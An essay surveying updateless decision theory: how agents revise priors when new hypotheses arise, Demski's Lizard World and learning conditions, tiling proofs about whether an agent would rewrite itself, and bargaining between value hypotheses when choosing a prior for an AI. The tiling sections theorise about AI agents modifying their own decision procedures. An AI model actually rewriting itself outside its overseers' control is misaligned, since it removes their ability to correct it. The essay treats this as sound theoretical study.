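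Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then discover that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, since you would have done so if you had known of all four from the outset. This raises your probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. But such reasoning needs care, because in the coin example, dividing probability equally among heads, the lion and Stonehenge gives the wrong answer.

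He thinks the arguments apply only while the old prior still has authority for the agent. A new hypothesis can remove that authority by making the agent realize it would have started from different probabilities. Usually this affects only a few beliefs. Someone who learns of a new political position will revise their beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

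### Holding probability in reserve

An agent might avoid some of this trouble by setting probability aside for ideas it hasn't had. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this proposal in 2016 as open-minded Bayesianism, which is distinct from open-minded updatelessness. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines several versions of the proposal. In the hybrid version, the agent gives part of its prior to a catch-all for hypotheses nobody has formulated yet. It predicts using only the hypotheses it has formulated, and takes the prior for each new hypothesis out of the catch-all.

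Suppose the agent with hypotheses A and B had reserved half its prior. Then A has 1/3 and B has 1/6, still a ratio of two to one. If C takes 1/3 from the reserve, 1/6 is left over. Rescaling A, B and C so that they sum to one gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, as before. C can't take more than the whole reserve, so its rescaled share can't exceed 1/2. The reserve therefore limits the share a new hypothesis can receive, but the agent must choose the size of the reserve beforehand and then choose a share within that limit.

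It is also hard to say what the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", predicts. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) argues that agents don't always need a catch-all, and that those who include one should leave its prior and predictions indefinite. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson) holds that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth, and that the usual argument against this, which relies on catch-alls being defective, fails.

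If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis any positive prior, its predictions are guaranteed to merge with the true probabilities, for the same reason that two agents' opinions merge. An open-minded Bayesian keeps this guarantee once someone has formulated the true hypothesis, as long as only finitely many new hypotheses follow. But Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that it can lose the guarantee if new hypotheses never stop arriving.

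Suppose a coin is fair and the agent gives that hypothesis a prior of 1/2. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that exactly this sequence was bound to occur, and that the next toss has a 0.9 chance of heads. The agent gives this new hypothesis a prior of 1/1000, taken from its reserve. But the sequence had a probability of about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis and 1 under the new one. Once the agent counts the 20 tosses as evidence, the new hypothesis is about 2,000 times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent expects heads with a probability of nearly 0.9.

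Later tosses will count against this hypothesis, but someone can then propose another that fits the longer record. Each new hypothesis can start with a smaller share of the reserve than the last, if enough tosses come in between. The agent's predictions then never settle at 1/2, even though the agent has had the right hypothesis all along.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair, which they call forward-looking, gives new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past tosses the same probability as the agent's own predictions did. A new hypothesis with a prior of 1/1000 is therefore still only 1/500 as probable as the true hypothesis when it arrives. Since the probability reserved for new hypotheses is limited, they can't keep outweighing the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the agent's predictions for the next outcome then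 converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. They conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the entire future.

The drawback is that a new theory gains no probability from explaining facts that everyone already knew. An agent that asks what its prior should have been at time 0 may avoid this. Before any tosses, it had no reason to single out this sequence from the 1,048,576 possible ones. If it assigns probability 1/1000 to the idea that some sequence was bound to occur and spreads this evenly, the actual sequence gets about one in a billion. After 20 tosses, the idea is still 500 times less probable than a fair coin, just as under the repair. But a theory that would have seemed plausible beforehand could still gain probability from the old data. The problem, as with the two-tailed coin, is that the agent judges what its prior should have been after seeing the data.

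### What an updateless agent has to ask

Suppose an agent gave heads a prior of 1/1000 for no good reason, and now realizes that the coin could also land on its edge. If it follows reverse Bayesianism, tails stays 999 times as probable as heads, whatever probability it gives the edge. If the agent is updateless, it will therefore still refuse to pay Omega. Thinking of further hypotheses won't change this, since the rule preserves the ratio each time.

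In his preliminary note of October 2025, Schipper lets an agent drop its old prior. The agent has a degree of confidence in each of several priors and uses the one in which it has the most. When its awareness grows, it extends all of them by reverse Bayesianism and chooses again. Suppose it has 90 per cent confidence in a prior that gives some event probability 1/2, and 10 per cent in one that gives the event 2/3. Each prior can be extended in many ways. If the agent considers ten extensions of the first prior, with 9 per cent confidence in each, and only one extension of the second, with 10 per cent, it uses the extension of the second. It now considers the event twice as probable as its opposite, although it applied reverse Bayesianism at every step.

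The switch in this example depends on choosing a single prior. If the agent had averaged its priors, weighted by its confidence in each, it would have given the event a probability of about 0.52 both before and after extending them. The agent switches because it considered ten extensions of one prior and only one of the other, and this difference is not evidence about the event. Its degrees of confidence in the priors can also be as arbitrary as a single prior would have been.

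Pettigrew describes a more direct method. The agent chooses the prior it would have started with if it had known of all the possibilities, and then conditionalizes on its total evidence. An updateless agent can choose its prior this way without conditionalizing. But Macé and colleagues ask what prior the agent *should* have had, which may differ from the one it *would* have had. An agent that chose 1/1000 on a whim might have chosen something just as odd if it had known about edges. Pettigrew also assumes that rationality permits more than one prior, and thinks that no norm settles when an agent must give up the one it has. If he is right, there may be no single prior that the agent should have had. As he notes, those who think rationality fixes a unique set of probabilities don't need a rule for revising old probabilities, because they can work out the right ones for the enlarged set of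 possibilities from scratch.

Pettigrew also discusses agents that change their probabilities without any new evidence or new hypothesis. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4 and later changes it to 0.8. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the two forecasts' inaccuracies add up to 0.40 if it rains and 0.80 if it doesn't. Had the agent said 0.6 both times, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. Pettigrew replies that the agent can no longer change its first forecast when it makes the second, and that 0.8 may well turn out more accurate than 0.4.

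An updateless agent can't rely on this reply so easily, because it evaluates its whole course of action from time 0, when it could still have chosen 0.6 both times. If it could foresee that it would change its mind, it should have planned for that. It has an excuse when the change comes from a new hypothesis, since nobody can plan for a specific idea they haven't had. When it changes its prior after reflecting on hypotheses it already had, it has the same excuse only if it couldn't have foreseen the result.

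## When strange worlds in a broad prior keep an agent from learning

The problems so far have come from priors that leave something out. One remedy is a broad prior, which gives some probability to almost every hypothesis, so the agent seldom has to add one. This suits an agent that conditionalizes, but an updateless agent still gives weight to hypotheses that its evidence has ruled out. Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for AI systems, argues in *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) that a broad prior can therefore keep such an agent from learning what situation it is in.

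### Omega returns with the same coin

Demski begins with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. A week after the agent pays, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using last week's toss. It will return every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week, each time with the $10,000 prize on the usual terms.

Under the prior, being willing to pay on any one visit is worth $4,950, as in the original case, and these values add up across visits. Over fifty years Omega would come about 2,600 times. An agent that always pays loses $260,000 after tails and gains $26 million after heads, so its policy has an expected value of $12.87 million. Paying on only the first ten visits is worth $49,500. If the visits go on forever, the agent must discount later money to keep the totals finite, but paying every time is still best. So an updateless agent pays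 every week for as long as Omega asks.

Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and he expects the feeling to be stronger if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. However, one reader was content to pay for fifty years, and another thought the case much like a single mugging in which the agent pays in instalments. The second reader seems right. The agent knew on the first visit that the coin had landed tails, and it learns nothing more about the coin afterwards, so any reason the coin gives it to stop in week 100 was already a reason to refuse in the first week. Demski later said that the case conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and that his other case makes the point better.

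### Lizard World

In the other case, the agent's prior gives some probability to its ending up in Lizard World and not on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy, including what it would do on Earth, is the one an updateful agent would follow. (They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.)

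Let *e* be the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* the reward, measured in dollars that are each worth as much to the agent as the last. Suppose that on Earth the agent will meet Omega once. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 on Earth and nothing in Lizard World, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing on Earth and *R* in Lizard World. Refusing is therefore better if

*eR* > 4,950(1 − *e*).

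Demski sets *e* at 1/2, so any reward above $4,950 is enough. If *e* is 1/1000, the reward has to exceed about $4.9 million, and if *e* is one in a million, about $5 billion. The agent refuses even when it can see that it is on Earth, because it still weighs Lizard World by its prior.

An updateful agent would refuse Omega too, so these lizards only take away the updateless agent's usual advantage. But lizards could reward any behavior, such as never wearing a coat on Earth. In winter, an updateful agent on Earth would then put on a coat, while an updateless agent may go without one because of lizards it knows it will never meet. The two kinds of agent are sure to make the same choices only when branches don't affect each other, and that never happens if the prior is broad enough to include a lizard world for every choice.

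As Demski points out, people who say that an updateless agent pays Omega are therefore making two unstated assumptions: the agent has lived long enough to recognize the situation, and nothing else in its prior gives it a strong enough reason to act differently. He thinks the second is implausible for an agent with a broad prior.

A variant in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) helps explain when an updateless agent does use its evidence. Omega asks for $10 after heads. After tails, it pays $100 to agents that would have handed over the $10. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration tosses first.

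Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw. Then the agent should estimate the bias from the tosses and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row would raise its estimate to 11/12, so it should refuse. Now suppose Omega averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten heads then raises the expected prize even when the tosses come out differently, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw. So the agent acts on its evidence when its response matters only in branches where it has that evidence. Lizard World breaks this condition, because the lizards reward the agent for what it would do after seeing that it is on Earth.

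### Whether the prior is to blame

Some readers blamed the prior rather than updatelessness. One pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian might give a high probability to a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so would never eat one. The reader asked how this differed from Lizard World, and why a reasonable prior would not solve both problems by giving such beings little weight.

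Demski accepted the comparison but thought that updateless agents were worse off. They face the problem of the apple-hating God as well as Lizard World, and he considered Lizard World harder to deal with. Unlike an updateless agent, an updateful agent can at least lower its probability for the God if it finds evidence against him, and can dismiss Lizard World as soon as it sees that it is on Earth.

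The same reader saw this as more a problem for philosophy than for learning, since the prior may not be purely subjective and working out what it should contain is part of philosophy. Demski agreed that the issue was closely related to philosophical problems. An open-minded agent could act on the reader's suggestion directly. If it concluded that Lizard World should have had a prior of one in a million instead of 1/2, it would pay Omega unless the reward was above $5 billion. But it would have to judge, without relying on the fact that it is on Earth, how implausible lizards would have seemed at time 0.

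Giving strange worlds a low prior helps only if their rewards are limited. If no reward can be worth more than $1 billion to the agent, a single Lizard World is harmless once its prior is below about one in 200,000. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might put it below that threshold, since a world whose inhabitants care specifically about Earth takes longer to describe. However, the lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, and then the description need not mention Earth. If utility is bounded, rewarding each world separately would leave a smaller reward for what the agent does on Earth. But the lizards could make the whole reward depend on refusing every mugging in every world, so that one payment on Earth would forfeit all of it.

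Another reader expected strange worlds to cancel out, since lizards have a systematic effect only if the worlds that reward an action outweigh the worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but doubted that everything cancels. He claimed only that an agent whose broad prior was not designed with this problem in mind would often be influenced more by other branches than by what it knows about its own branch.

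The cancelling must be more exact when the stakes are higher. Suppose Lizard World has a prior of 1/1000 and offers $10 million for refusing, which adds $10,000 to the expected value of refusing. Anti-lizards that reward paying need to add only a little over half as much to the expected value of paying for the agent to pay. But if the lizards offer $1 billion, they add $1 million, and the anti-lizards must match that to within half a per cent. A prior would have to be very well balanced to achieve this for every choice the agent faces.

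A third suggestion was that agents spend their limited computing power on likelier worlds. Lizards with similar limits would have little reason to think about Earth, and lizards that didn't think about Earth would have nothing to offer. This is sensible advice, but an agent that has already thought of Lizard World still needs a reason to give that world less weight before it can justify ignoring it.

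### Two conditions that would let the agent learn

Demski proposes two conditions that would rule out this failure. Let *P*₀ be the agent's prior, and let *P*ₙ be what that prior would become if the agent conditionalized on everything it had observed up to time *n*.

Under the condition he calls eventual learning, the agent chooses at each time *t* as an updateless agent would, but uses the beliefs it would have had at time *f*(*t*) instead of its original prior. The function *f*(*t*) must grow without limit, so the agent eventually takes every observation into account.

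Suppose the agent uses beliefs that are always ten weeks old. If Omega asks every week about the same coin toss, the agent pays for ten weeks and stops in the eleventh, when its beliefs include the fact that the coin landed tails. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because its ten-week-old beliefs still give the new coin an even chance. It also ignores Lizard World once it has known for ten weeks that it is on Earth. Conditionalizing on old evidence makes the agent behave more like the updateless agent of the standard examples.

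The agent no longer does what is best by its original prior, by which it gives up about $12.8 million over fifty years when it refuses to pay for the repeated toss after the tenth visit. The delay is also arbitrary. If Omega announced tails and then waited ten weeks before asking for the money, this agent would refuse. The definition allows a delay of zero, which makes the agent fully updateful. Demski wants slower learning than that, and he doesn't claim that eventual learning is a true requirement of rationality.

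His other condition, learning-UDT, keeps the agent updateless and restricts its prior. For every *n*, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to *P*ₙ. This includes the original prior, *P*₀, so the agent can meet the condition only if the same decisions are eventually best according to both that prior and each of its updated beliefs.

*P*₀ and the beliefs that include tails agree when there is a new coin each week, but they never agree when the same coin is used every week. In that case, paying forever is best under *P*₀ and refusing forever is best under the beliefs that include tails, so no behaviour satisfies the condition. An agent that satisfies the condition must have a prior that gives little or no weight to worlds where one branch keeps depending on another forever.

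Demski imagines a critic objecting that an agent that assumes a limit on the links between branches is deluding itself unless reality imposes that limit. He concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule out his two cases. But he compares the assumption to one that learning theorists already make. An agent can't safely explore if any untried action might be a deadly trap, so learning theorists often assume that there are no such traps, though nobody thinks this is literally true. Demski also suggests that a finite agent can believe in only finitely many links between branches at once, which might provide the limit without a further assumption.

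It remains open whether any prior can meet the condition and still be broad enough for the agent to learn that it faces a counterfactual mugging. MATS, a research mentoring programme, reports in its profile *Abram Demski* that Demski has since made combining updatelessness with learning a lower priority. He now works on trust between updateful agents.

The imaginary critic mainly objects that both conditions make the agent ignore good reasons, because an updateless agent departs from what is best in its own branch only when it expects to gain more in another. Demski answers that "'prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'". The agent should accept the lizards' offer if it trusts its prior, but if it gave the lizards a probability of 1/2 by mistake, its reason to accept rests on that mistake and isn't a good one.

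### Which updates are safe

Both conditions require the agent to take more of its evidence into account, but they don't specify which evidence it can safely use. Martín Soto, who raised the worry that nobody can tell safe changes of mind from unsafe ones, described the trade-off in 2024. An agent that lets its choice depend on a piece of information can respond better to the world it is in, but others may foresee that dependence and exploit it, as the normal predictor does to Alice in Chicken.

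Ideally, the agent would use information when that is safe and ignore it otherwise. Soto argues that no rule can do this for every prior. If the agent looks at the information before deciding whether to use it, the information has already influenced the agent, and others can exploit that. Otherwise the agent has to decide by its prior, and may choose badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early work on timeless decision theory prompted Dai's proposal, replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in this description. An updateless agent, he said, doesn't need to avoid information. For it, learning means responding to new information the way its past self would have wanted. Knowing more could harm it only if some perverse agent punished it for knowing and harmed itself by doing so.

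Soto agreed that an updateless agent can plan to use its evidence, and often will, but argued that its past self has to decide in advance which evidence to use, when it may know very little. Two agents with different priors may also adopt plans that clash. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to find a way to coordinate. Soto is less sure, because greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of oneself, and bargaining may be more like playing against a copy.

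These two positions are compatible up to a point. An updateless agent never expects to lose by learning something, as Yudkowsky says, but that expectation comes from its own prior and is only as reliable as that prior. The agent that goes without a coat also responds to its evidence exactly as its past self would have wanted.

Demski hopes for a compromise in which an agent facing repeated muggings pays some of the time, perhaps through bargaining between its hypotheses. Soto objected that this only spreads the trade-off over several decisions, since the agent must still either pay or refuse each time. He would rather study which updates are likely to be safe given people's actual beliefs and surroundings. Demski replied that the main results of theories with unrealistic assumptions often still hold when those assumptions are relaxed.

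A defender of open-minded updatelessness gave a more practical answer. If an agent knows of a specific reason why revising its prior would be harmful, such as another agent that punishes revision, it can take that into account and may decide to stop revising. If it knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that revising does more harm than good. This seems right as a rule for deciding what to do next, though it doesn't protect the agent from dangers it hasn't thought of.

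### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

Demski's critic also objects that an agent that departs from its original prior does worse as judged by that prior, so at the start it has a reason to rewrite itself to keep using that prior. The agent with ten-week-old beliefs could gain about $12.8 million by making itself pay Omega every week. A decision theory that recommends its own replacement seems inconsistent in some way.

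*Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with research on this problem, describes self-endorsement as a severe test that most existing decision theories fail. But a theory could pass this test, or be the one a self-modifying agent ends up with, and still not be good. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a causal decision theorist that could rewrite itself to refuse a certain kind of blackmail. The blackmailer reads the agent's original program and predicts what another copy will do. The agent reasons that rewriting itself won't affect the other copy, so it doesn't. It would have done better to reason that if it rewrites itself, the copy will too. The paper concludes that such agents would not rewrite themselves into anything satisfactory.

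In 2024, Demski could reply to his critic that nobody had proved that updateless agents pass the test either. The following year, Demski and colleagues published such proofs, which they described as mathematical sketches. The researchers say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. In their model, a self-modification forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some later observation. They assume the world is fair, meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on what it outwardly does, not on how it comes to do it. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never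 strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later self. Their main theorem therefore concerns Dai's first version of the theory, in which the agent chooses one action at a time. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Forcing a later action is worth the same as making no modification and taking that action later anyway.
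2. This can't be better than taking whichever later action is best.
3. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same rule and choose the best action, so it gains nothing by forcing one.

The proof needs several assumptions besides fairness. Each modification may change only one later response and may not force further modifications. The action that looks best to the later self must also fit the best joint plan. The agent must value its later choice as highly as the best available option, even though it doesn't know which option that will be. Demski and colleagues list this last assumption among the proof's weaknesses and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

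*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up to their paper, summarizes these requirements as a coherent prior and logical omniscience (knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs). It argues that a small error in the agent's estimate of its later choice makes self-modification look better by at most the amount of the error. If the agent faces the same kind of decision many times, the average error shrinks to zero. If its proofs are correct, the agent doesn't need perfect foresight, but it does need other things, such as a commitment to keep trying every option.

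### An agent that doubts its prior

None of these theorems covers an agent that expects to revise its prior. They use one prior throughout, and the main proof requires the agent to be certain that its later choices will maximize expected utility under that prior. An open-minded agent can't be certain of this, so the proof fails at its third step.

Whether such an agent would want to stop itself from revising its prior depends on whether it trusts its later judgment. Suppose the agent with a prior of 1/1000 for heads will reflect on that prior before it meets Omega. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of moving to 1/2 and a 90 per cent chance of staying at 1/1000. Omega can foresee the result of this reflection, which doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

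If the agent is sure that 1/1000 is right, it sees reflection as a risk. Reflection might move its prior to 1/2, which would make it pay Omega, and by its present prior that policy is worth −$89.90. The expected loss from reflecting is $8.99, so the agent would pay up to that amount to prevent the change.

Now suppose the agent regards whichever prior it ends up with as the right one. Its present probability for heads should then be the average of the two, which is 0.0509. At that probability, committing now to pay is worth about $414, committing to refuse is worth nothing, and reflecting first, then paying only if it arrives at 1/2, is worth $495. The agent therefore prefers to reflect before deciding.

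Demski's critic denies that an agent could prefer another prior in this way, and cites a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein that an agent expects its own beliefs to be the most useful. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what his are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs.

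The critic then asks why the agent needs to revise its prior at all. If it trusts its later beliefs, it could treat them as evidence and include them in its original plan. This works in the example because there are only two priors the agent might arrive at. But an agent that plans for every prior it might adopt has to represent all of them in advance, and its later beliefs may be at least as complex as its present ones. For a finite agent, changing priors when the time comes may take fewer resources or even be necessary.

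Demski and colleagues consider realistic agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them. The early probabilities of such an agent can be almost anything because it hasn't had time to think, so Demski and colleagues call its prior "terrible" and concede that commitments based on it would be more or less arbitrary. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would let it act as though it had updated whenever that was an advantage, but they haven't proved this.

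Even an agent that never doubts its prior may want to rewrite itself if the fairness assumption fails. One reader of Demski's post described how this could happen to an agent that chooses actions by what they are evidence for. Under its prior, its decision now and its decision later may be correlated with different things. The reader gave the example of a person programming an AI system that will make some choice a thousand years later, running on a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the machine's is correlated with those of other superintelligent machines.

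Suppose a machine will later choose whether to give up 1 unit of utility to cooperate with distant machines. The machine would treat its own cooperation as evidence that the others cooperate too, so it may think cooperating is worthwhile. Its programmer gets no such evidence from forcing it to refuse. The programmer expects just as many of the others to cooperate either way, and so prefers to force a refusal, which keeps the 1 unit. The programmer therefore doesn't want to leave the machine free to decide, even though they have the same prior and the same goals.

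This violates the assumption that forcing a later action is worth the same as having the later self choose it. Demski agreed that this is a large assumption, but thought any proof in favour of updatelessness would need something like it. He regards such assumptions as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if an updateless agent rewrote itself only when these assumptions failed, and then chose a sensible successor given the circumstances. The reader accepted that the assumption would probably block the counterexample, but would not rely on it in practice without an argument that it usually holds.

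## Choosing a prior for an AI when nobody knows which is right

An agent may want to change its prior even when it has thought of every relevant hypothesis, because it has reconsidered how probable each one should have been. Demski's 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness contains a thought experiment about this, in which people building an AI system know what it should want but not what prior to give it.

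### Two candidate priors

Suppose we know the correct human utility function and can build an updateless AI that maximizes it, so we only have to choose its prior. Demski's imaginary critic would give the AI exactly our own prior. With a much broader prior, the AI would give up things we value for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, such as Lizard World. If its prior already contained too much knowledge, it would turn down trades between branches, such as paying Omega, that we would have been glad to make.

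But nobody can write down their own prior in full. Suppose we have narrowed ours down to two candidates, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and only the AI will be able to find out which is right. Suppose also that *P*₁ is right, and that an AI that kept giving both equal weight would cause a catastrophe by *P*₁'s standards. The critic concedes that the AI should find out which one is right and then use it. So the AI should be updateful about this question, even if it is updateless about others.

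Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI. We are still working out which prior to use, so we shouldn't commit to the one we have now. In his view, we are unsure which beliefs we endorse as well as which we have.

Suppose, for example, that *P*₁ gives heads on Omega's coin a probability of 1/1000 and *P*₂ gives it 1/2. An AI that weights the two priors equally gives heads a probability of 0.2505 and values the policy of paying at about $2,430, so it pays. If *P*₁ is the prior we endorse, we should expect that policy to lose money, and with higher stakes it could be disastrous.

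A forum user called cousin_it doubted that the AI needs to be updateful to avoid this. In his example, one of two envelopes contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. Nobody knows which is which, but a long computation would reveal it. An updateless AI can have the prior "the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation picks out". If it has time, it runs the computation and gains $100. If it doesn't, it leaves both envelopes closed, because guessing would lose $4,950 on average.

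The same device works for Omega's coin if the AI's prior gives heads whatever probability we turn out to endorse. Paying only if it finds that we endorse *P*₂ is then worth $2,475, while paying regardless is worth $2,430, so the AI checks what we endorse without changing its prior.

However, the device works only if the prior correlates our endorsement with the coin. Suppose the AI is undecided about which of the two probabilities for heads is right and about which we endorse, and treats the two questions as independent. Paying regardless is still worth $2,430, but paying only if we endorse *P*₂ is now worth half that, so the AI pays regardless of what it learns about our endorsement. An updateful AI with this prior wouldn't treat our endorsement as evidence about the coin, so conditionalizing on it wouldn't help. To act as we want, the AI has to replace its prior with the one we endorse.

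### Puppies and rainbows

Demski answered cousin_it with an example about values instead of probabilities, and developed it in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025). The example concerns value learning, where an AI starts out unsure what humans want and finds out by observing them. An AI that simply believes whatever people tell it they want would count as a value learner.

Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. An AI can fill the universe with one or the other, and within three seconds of being switched on it will know which one humans value. In rainbow-world, rainbows are worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90, because they are harder to make, and rainbows are worth nothing. The AI has four possible policies: always make puppies, always make rainbows, make what humans value, or make what they don't value.

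Making whatever humans value has the highest expected utility, (100 + 90)/2 = 95. So an updateless AI learns what humans want and acts on it, as cousin_it said.

This changes if the hypotheses are what Demski calls nosy neighbours, a name he credits to the forum user Diffractor. A nosy hypothesis about values assigns value to what happens even in worlds where it is false. In the second version of the example, if humans value puppies, then puppies count as much in rainbow-world as in puppy-world, and if humans value rainbows, the same is true of rainbows. The table gives each policy's expected utility in both versions. The brackets show its value first if humans value rainbows, then if they value puppies.

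| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 (0, 90) | 90 (0, 180) |
| Always make rainbows | 50 (100, 0) | 100 (200, 0) |
| Make the opposite of what humans value | 0 (0, 0) | 95 (100, 90) |
| Make what humans value | 95 (100, 90) | 95 (100, 90) |

With nosy hypotheses, the AI always makes rainbows, even when it can see that it is in puppy-world. In either world, rainbows add 50 to its expected utility and puppies add 45.

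This can happen even if the hypotheses are only partly nosy. Suppose each hypothesis gives what happens in the other world a fraction *n* of the weight it gives to what happens in its own. In puppy-world, puppies add 45 and rainbows add 50*n*, so the AI stops learning once *n* is above 0.9. If rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, it would stop once *n* was above 0.09.

A hypothesis can be nosy even if the AI only counts puppies in worlds where humans value puppies, because puppy-world can contain facts about what the AI would have done in rainbow-world. For instance, someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. Demski argues that mathematics alone may be enough, because it contains a description of both worlds, or at least a good approximation. Nosiness can also come from beliefs rather than values. For example, Omega might simulate rainbow-world from inside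 puppy-world and create or destroy puppies according to what it finds.

When cousin_it asked for a case where a nosy hypothesis makes sense, Demski replied that his argument doesn't need one, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. But he also thinks that some nosy values are reasonable, and this seems right. People who oppose torture usually think it would be wrong even in a world where they had grown up approving of it. So he doesn't want to give nosy hypotheses probability zero, though that would solve the problem. Another reader suggested telling the AI to match the values it observes around it rather than satisfy them everywhere. That would also work, but only by assuming that human values aren't nosy.

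### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski proposes choosing the policy as if the hypotheses were parties to a bargain. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) explores a similar idea in ethics, where parts of one person, each committed to a different moral theory, bargain over what that person does.

A bargain needs a default, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. Demski uses the policy an updateful agent would follow. Let *U*ₕ(*π*) be the expected utility of policy *π* if hypothesis *h* is true, and let *π*₀ be the default. The AI then chooses the policy that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses, of the gains

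*U*ₕ(*π*) − *U*ₕ(*π*₀).

This is the Nash bargaining solution. As one reader pointed out, two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that make things worse under any hypothesis. With that restriction, the AI does at least as well as an updateful AI would have, whichever hypothesis is true.

In the version with nosy hypotheses, the default is to make what humans value, which is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. No policy improves on both figures. Always making rainbows raises the first to 200 but lowers the second to 0, and making the opposite of what humans value leaves both unchanged. Splitting each world between puppies and rainbows doesn't help either, since gaining 10 units under the rainbow hypothesis means losing 9 under the puppy hypothesis. The result is therefore worth the same as the updateful policy. By the AI's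 prior this is 95, which is 5 less than always making rainbows.

Demski points out that a policy chosen this way is still updateless, but under a different prior. If every policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under another, then the chosen policy has the highest expected utility under some weighting of the hypotheses. He calls that weighting the "fair" prior and the prior the AI started with its "honest" prior. Here, the fair prior gives rainbows 9/19 and puppies 10/19. At those odds, rainbows and puppies add the same expected utility in each world, so all four policies tie at about 94.7. Making what humans value is therefore optimal under the fair prior, but so are the other three policies. To choose it over them, the AI also has to know about the default.

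Bargaining can also improve on the updateful policy, though Demski's numbers don't show this. Suppose instead that puppies are easier to make in rainbow-world and rainbows are easier to make in puppy-world. Rainbow-world can have 120 worth of puppies or 100 worth of rainbows, and puppy-world can have 90 worth of puppies or 130 worth of rainbows. Both hypotheses are still fully nosy.

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected utility at even odds |
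|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 210 | 105 |
| Always make rainbows | 230 | 0 | 115 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 130 | 120 | 125 |

Making the opposite of what humans value is now 30 better than the default under either hypothesis, so the product of the gains is 900. No other policy or mixture of policies has a higher product. At even odds, an ordinary updateless AI chooses the same policy. But it makes only rainbows if its prior for rainbows is above 6/11, and only puppies if that prior is below 9/22. Geometric UDT makes the opposite of what humans value at any odds.

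Demski also suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities, so that the result depends less on how the prior is divided up. Without weights, splitting one hypothesis into two near-copies would give it more influence. The usual method is to raise each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. If the prior for rainbows is 3/4, the AI gives about 11 per cent of rainbow-world back to rainbows, and the gains become about 41 if humans value rainbows and 16.5 if they value puppies. An ordinary updateless AI with that prior would leave nothing for humans who value puppies.

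Under this trade, humans who value puppies would find themselves with an AI that knows this and makes only rainbows. They would be better off by their own values, but only because of puppies in a world that doesn't exist. If their values turned out not to be nosy, they would get nothing they value. To guard against that, the AI could include the hypothesis that humans value puppies only in their own world. But under that hypothesis, making fewer puppies in puppy-world is always a loss, so including it blocks the trade completely.

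### Two objections to the bargain

Demski acknowledges that a bargain is easy to block, and confirmed in reply to a reader that a single pair of opposed hypotheses is enough. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, no policy can benefit both. A policy that affects neither gives each a gain of zero, which makes the whole product zero however much the other hypotheses gain. The AI is then indifferent between the default and a policy that improves on it for the others.

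One repair is to multiply only the gains of hypotheses that can gain, while still forbidding losses for the rest. That would help if the opposed pair concerned something unrelated to the other hypotheses. It would not help if every hypothesis had an exact opposite, because any policy that was better under one hypothesis would be worse under another. Demski expects this to be common when an AI gets its set of hypotheses from machine learning. He suggests requiring improvement only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values. But someone must decide which hypotheses to leave out, which is much like deciding which ones deserve a low prior.

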